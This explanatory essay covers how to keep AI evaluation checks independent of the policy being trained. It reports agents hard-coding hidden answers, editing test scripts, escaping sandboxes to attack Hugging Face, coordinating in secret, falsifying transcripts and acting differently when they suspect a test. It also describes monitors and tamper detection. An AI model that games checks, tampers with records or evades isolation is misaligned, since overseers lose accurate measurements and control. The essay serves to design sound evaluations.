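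How developers respond to an alarm also affects how independent the check stays. Fixing a verifier bug that people have confirmed by reading outputs is fairly safe, because the fix would be right even if the check did not exist. Adjusting the learning rate until the alarm stops selects for training runs that don't trigger the check, and those runs may still be hacking the reward.

### Budgets, sealed checks, separate teams and rotation

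A query budget has the best theoretical support, from Dwork and colleagues and from Blum and Hardt. But their experiments used fixed labels, so they don't show how well a budget protects a judge with exploitable errors. Recording every query is useful even without a strict limit, because a reader who knows that a score is the best of 30 can allow for it. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the score of every version tested and capping the number of private versions, for example at three at a time.

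Developers can seal a final check by leaving some prompts, and ideally a separate judge, unused until all choices are final. Kaggle does this by ranking contestants at the end on data that never affected the public leaderboard. In the contest that Blum and Hardt studied, that data made up 8,400 of the 12,000 test examples. A sealed check works because nobody can tune to results that nobody has seen, but it works only once. If the policy fails and the developer retrains it and runs the check again, the second result no longer comes from a sealed check.

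Having a separate team run the check limits what developers learn between uses. Google's guidance for developers distinguishes development evaluations, which run throughout training, from assurance evaluations, which a group outside the development team usually runs at the end of key milestones. Only high-level insights from assurance evaluations go back into training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the same arrangement for content safety and adds that the evaluators withhold their prompts from the model team to prevent overfitting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published three months later, describes red teaming (deliberate attempts to find failures) by specialists outside the development team, who also pass on high-level findings. It does not mention withheld prompts, though the practice may have continued.

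These documents describe a policy but do not measure how well it works. Even a high-level finding, such as "The model gives unsafe medical advice", is enough to prompt developers to create a new training dataset, and after several rounds the model could be well fitted to the categories the evaluators test.

Rotation, or replacing the prompts from time to time, removes accumulated sampling luck but can also shift scores. In the ImageNet study, even a careful copy of a test set shifted them by more than 10 points. A developer who changed prompts in the middle of a run could mistake such a shift for hacking. Scoring a few old checkpoints on both the old and new prompts shows how much of the change comes from the prompts. The same precaution applies to rotating judges, the only kind of rotation that also addresses systematic errors.

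Google DeepMind has since tried a stricter form of sealing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with outside partners, including the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The test runs inside a cryptographically protected computing environment, so Google cannot see the prompts and the evaluators cannot see the model's weights. This is an improvement on relying on a developer's promise not to look, but the developer could still learn from the scores. If a company submitted 30 versions and released the one that scored best, it would still be selecting for luck and for the graders' mistakes.

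## Models that recognise the check or can reach it

The policy itself can also undermine a check. Suppose an agent has to write the calendar program, and the developer will score it on dates that the agent has not seen. This can go wrong in several ways:

- the agent finds the hidden dates and hard-codes those answers too
- the agent changes the test script so that any program passes
- the agent recognises the task as a test and writes honest calendar logic, although it would hard-code the answers in ordinary work

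In the first two cases, the program gets a score it doesn't deserve. In the third, the score is correct for this program but a poor guide to the agent's other work. Isolating the check helps with the first two problems but barely helps with the third.

### Agents that obtain the grading material

In late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, collected several evaluators' examples of models cheating. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had seen models change the scoring code or find the answers used to check their work. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. The models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts many of the benchmarks.

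NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. This is the right standard for a held-out check, because a copied answer is not evidence of ability in either case.

Newer cases suggest the effect on scores can be very large. Rogero cites an audit by the coding tool company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. Another model reviewed the attempts and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. If a model retrieves solutions at that rate and passes 80% of tasks, it has demonstrably solved only about 30% by itself. Its real ability could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, because it might have solved some of the others without retrieving the solution.

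The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model it has tested for cheating has attempted it. When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI used a language-model monitor to find the attempts and treats the counts as lower bounds.

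AISI found no clear trend with capability. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, whose work NIST describes, gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Impossible tasks are a useful addition to a held-out check because a model can pass them only by cheating or because the test is faulty.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Each agent was supposed to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents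 discussed with one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags, so they hardly needed an answer key. But they had read about the benchmark and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

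OpenAI's version of the grader did not run this second check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. An agent that believes a check affects its score may therefore look for it, even if the check has no effect on its reward.

METR's conclusion about motives is plausible but not certain. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They inferred motives largely from the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which can be incomplete. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. METR did not investigate that event, so its finding about motives may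 not apply to it.

Training probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and found that searches for hidden files and evaluation code had become more common and that training had reinforced them. A check that is safe from the policy at the start of a run may not be safe at the end, because the policy can learn to search for it, much as it can learn to please graders in general.

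### Running the check out of reach

For a coding task, separating the check from the agent means running the hidden tests somewhere else, after the agent has finished, on a copy of its work:

1. While the agent works, its environment contains no hidden tests, reference answers or saved results, and no project history that includes the real fix.
2. When the agent submits its work, the developer ends the run, revokes the agent's access and freezes its files.
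3. The developer copies only the requested files to a fresh environment on another machine, leaving behind any test scripts and settings that the agent could have changed.
4. The program runs there on the hidden inputs, without network access. A separate process holds the expected answers and compares them with the output.
5. The results go to a place that no agent can read, including agents in later runs.

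The tests should run only after the agent has finished, because feedback can reveal them to the agent. Rogero cites a METR report that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. The separate process in step 4 matters because the agent also wrote the submitted program. If the expected answers are on the same machine, the program may be able to read them while the tests run.

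Scoring a clean copy can hide evidence of tampering. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, for example, it would have hidden Gemini's rewrite of the test script. The developer should therefore keep the original folder and check it for unexpected changes.

Agents also need to be isolated from one another, because one agent's discovery about the grading can help all the others. The July agents worked in separate environments but shared an internal service for installing software, which they used as a message board. OpenAI had tested these environments beforehand, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

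Isolation can therefore fail even when a developer has been careful, so someone has to watch for attempts to break it. In one of AISI's evaluations, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after a different incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming them, including tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring.

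OpenAI has added stronger isolation too, and now monitors the written reasoning in all training runs and evaluations where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This should reduce the incentive to attack the scoring, since much of the July activity concerned tasks that no model had solved. But the graders have to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, or a policy could earn reward by giving up on the hard ones.

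### When one action corrupts several measurements

A test can run on a secure machine and still rely on information that the agent has falsified. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements so that they all indicate success even though it has not achieved the intended result.

In the best-known example, a short Python program represents a vault containing a diamond. Some lines of code act as a robber and others as a protector. Three measurements then check whether the vault's contents are shiny enough, whether they are hard enough, and whether a printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond".

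| What the code does | Is the diamond there? | Shine | Hardness | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Removes the diamond | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Removes the diamond and swaps the vault for a convincing fake | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In the last row, the swap corrupts all three measurements, so their agreement is no evidence that the diamond is still there. More generally, suppose the diamond is gone and each of $k$ measurements wrongly reports it present with probability $e$, independently of the others. If there is also a probability $t$ that a single action has corrupted them all, the probability that they all report success is

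$$t + (1-t)\,e^k$$

With $e$ at 10% and three measurements, this is 0.1% if $t$ is zero and 2.1% if $t$ is 2%. Ten measurements would lower the second figure only to 2.0%. Adding checks removes the independent errors but leaves the shared one, as with a panel of judges.

Roger and colleagues wanted to detect such cases without knowing the true state of the vault. They had a trusted set of simple examples with no tampering and an untrusted set with some tampering. All three measurements indicated success in half of the untrusted training examples for the vault, but a fifth of those successes were fake. They started with a language model that could predict the measurements from the code, then tried to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones.

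On most of the four datasets, the best method used cases where the measurements disagreed. If two sensors report a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. A probe was trained to tell these cases from the trusted ones, then tested on whether it also recognised tampering that had fooled every sensor. On most datasets, the new methods beat simple baselines but did not match a detector trained on the true answers. The probe did worse than the simplest baselines on one dataset, so it is useful evidence but not a reliable safeguard. It can work only if the model represents incomplete tampering and successful tampering in similar enough ways.

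The researchers designed the tampering in the vault examples by hand, but in July 2026 agents tried tampering on their own. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that these were easily noticed tests of the technique. The agents also changed some logs of their actions, but the investigators did not see them alter the original record behind the transcripts. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that, according to OpenAI, to hide cheating, agents had targeted the systems that evaluate them, without affecting the records those systems reviewed.

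More successful tampering of this kind could defeat several held-out checks at once. A training judge, a held-out judge and a human reader may all work from the same transcript, so a convincing false entry could mislead all three. At least one check should therefore use a record that the agent cannot change, such as a log written by the machine that hosts its environment. A mismatch between that log and the transcript is a strong sign of tampering. A developer can examine whether two checks are separate by looking for a single change that would alter both results.

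### What a model's suspicion shows

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's own tests, the model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, November 2026).

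A high rate of suspicion does not by itself mean that a test understates hacking. Suppose the policy hacks at rate $g$ when it believes it is in a test and at rate $h$ when it doesn't. It holds that belief in a share $a$ of test runs and a share $b$ of ordinary work. If $g$ and $h$ are the same in both settings, the hacking rates are

$$H_{\text{test}} = a\,g + (1-a)\,h \qquad\qquad H_{\text{ordinary}} = b\,g + (1-b)\,h$$

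and the test understates ordinary hacking by

$$H_{\text{ordinary}} - H_{\text{test}} = (a-b)(h-g)$$

The difference is zero if the policy suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour. AISI's 96% is evidence only about $a$, and it is indirect, because a model can consider that a task might be a test without believing it.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour changes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude models a task containing a tempting shortcut. Telling the models in one line of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude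 Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

This effect is large, but it comes from one task and a few days of work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The experiment also tested how models respond to an explicit statement, which may differ from how they respond to their own suspicions. Fable 5.2 did cheat on another task, which had real flaws in its grading rather than a planted temptation. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, although it cheated only about a third as often on a benchmark of planted temptations.

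If $g$ is 7%, $h$ is 34%, $a$ is 96%, and the policy suspects a test in 10% of ordinary work, the test would show hacking in 8% of runs, while the ordinary rate would be 31%. The 10% is a guess and the other three inputs come from different experiments, so this example illustrates the risk but does not estimate it for any real model.

Recognition can also make a policy appear to improve during training when it has not. If the share of test runs in which the policy suspects a test rises from 20% to 96%, with everything else as above, measured hacking falls from 29% to 8% while ordinary hacking stays at 31%. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarises a study that seems to show a similar effect. Training substantially reduced covert misbehaviour, but part of the improvement reflected the models' awareness of the tests.

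Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough to measure how often it recognises one. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Anthropic found this using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used similar tools to look for cases where awareness shaped a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that a judge model found such a link in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. This measure is more informative than counting mentions, but it depends on how the judge interprets the activations. cheema also points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour,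 or in which direction. A model that suspects a test could become more careful, or try harder to satisfy the grader.

A developer can estimate the effect by running the same tasks with and without cues that suggest a test, as peralice did. This measures how sensitive the model is to those cues. To predict ordinary behaviour from the result, the developer must also estimate how often the model treats ordinary work as a possible test.

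### Scoring ordinary work afterwards

A check on ordinary outputs avoids much of this problem. The policy completes its normal tasks, and the developer later scores a random sample of the saved outputs. Nothing in the prompt can reveal which outputs the developer will pick, so the policy cannot behave differently on those. Because the sample is random, $a$ equals $b$ in the formula above. A specially built test, by contrast, may contain an unrealistic scenario or an unusually easy chance to cheat, which lets the policy recognise it as a test.

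Scoring training outputs with a held-out judge is a simple version of this method. It shows what the policy does in training, but a policy that can tell training from real use might behave differently after release. The developer therefore needs to score deployment outputs as well, where users' privacy permits. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. Transluce judged nearly 2% of the transcripts to contain severe cases.

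Developers can review transcripts on a very large scale. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic scanned its stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding all four is statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, even if they were typical of the incidents the scan was meant to find.

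Later scoring leaves a check's other weaknesses in place. The judge can still make the same mistakes as the training judge, the agent may have altered the record, and random samples can miss rare behaviour. The damage may also be done before the developer finds the problem. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the July evaluation. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

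Developers still need special tests for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. To judge how far to trust these tests, a developer can include some tasks that also occur in ordinary use and compare the hacking rates. If the policy hacks much less in the test than on the same kind of task in ordinary use, it has probably recognised the test.
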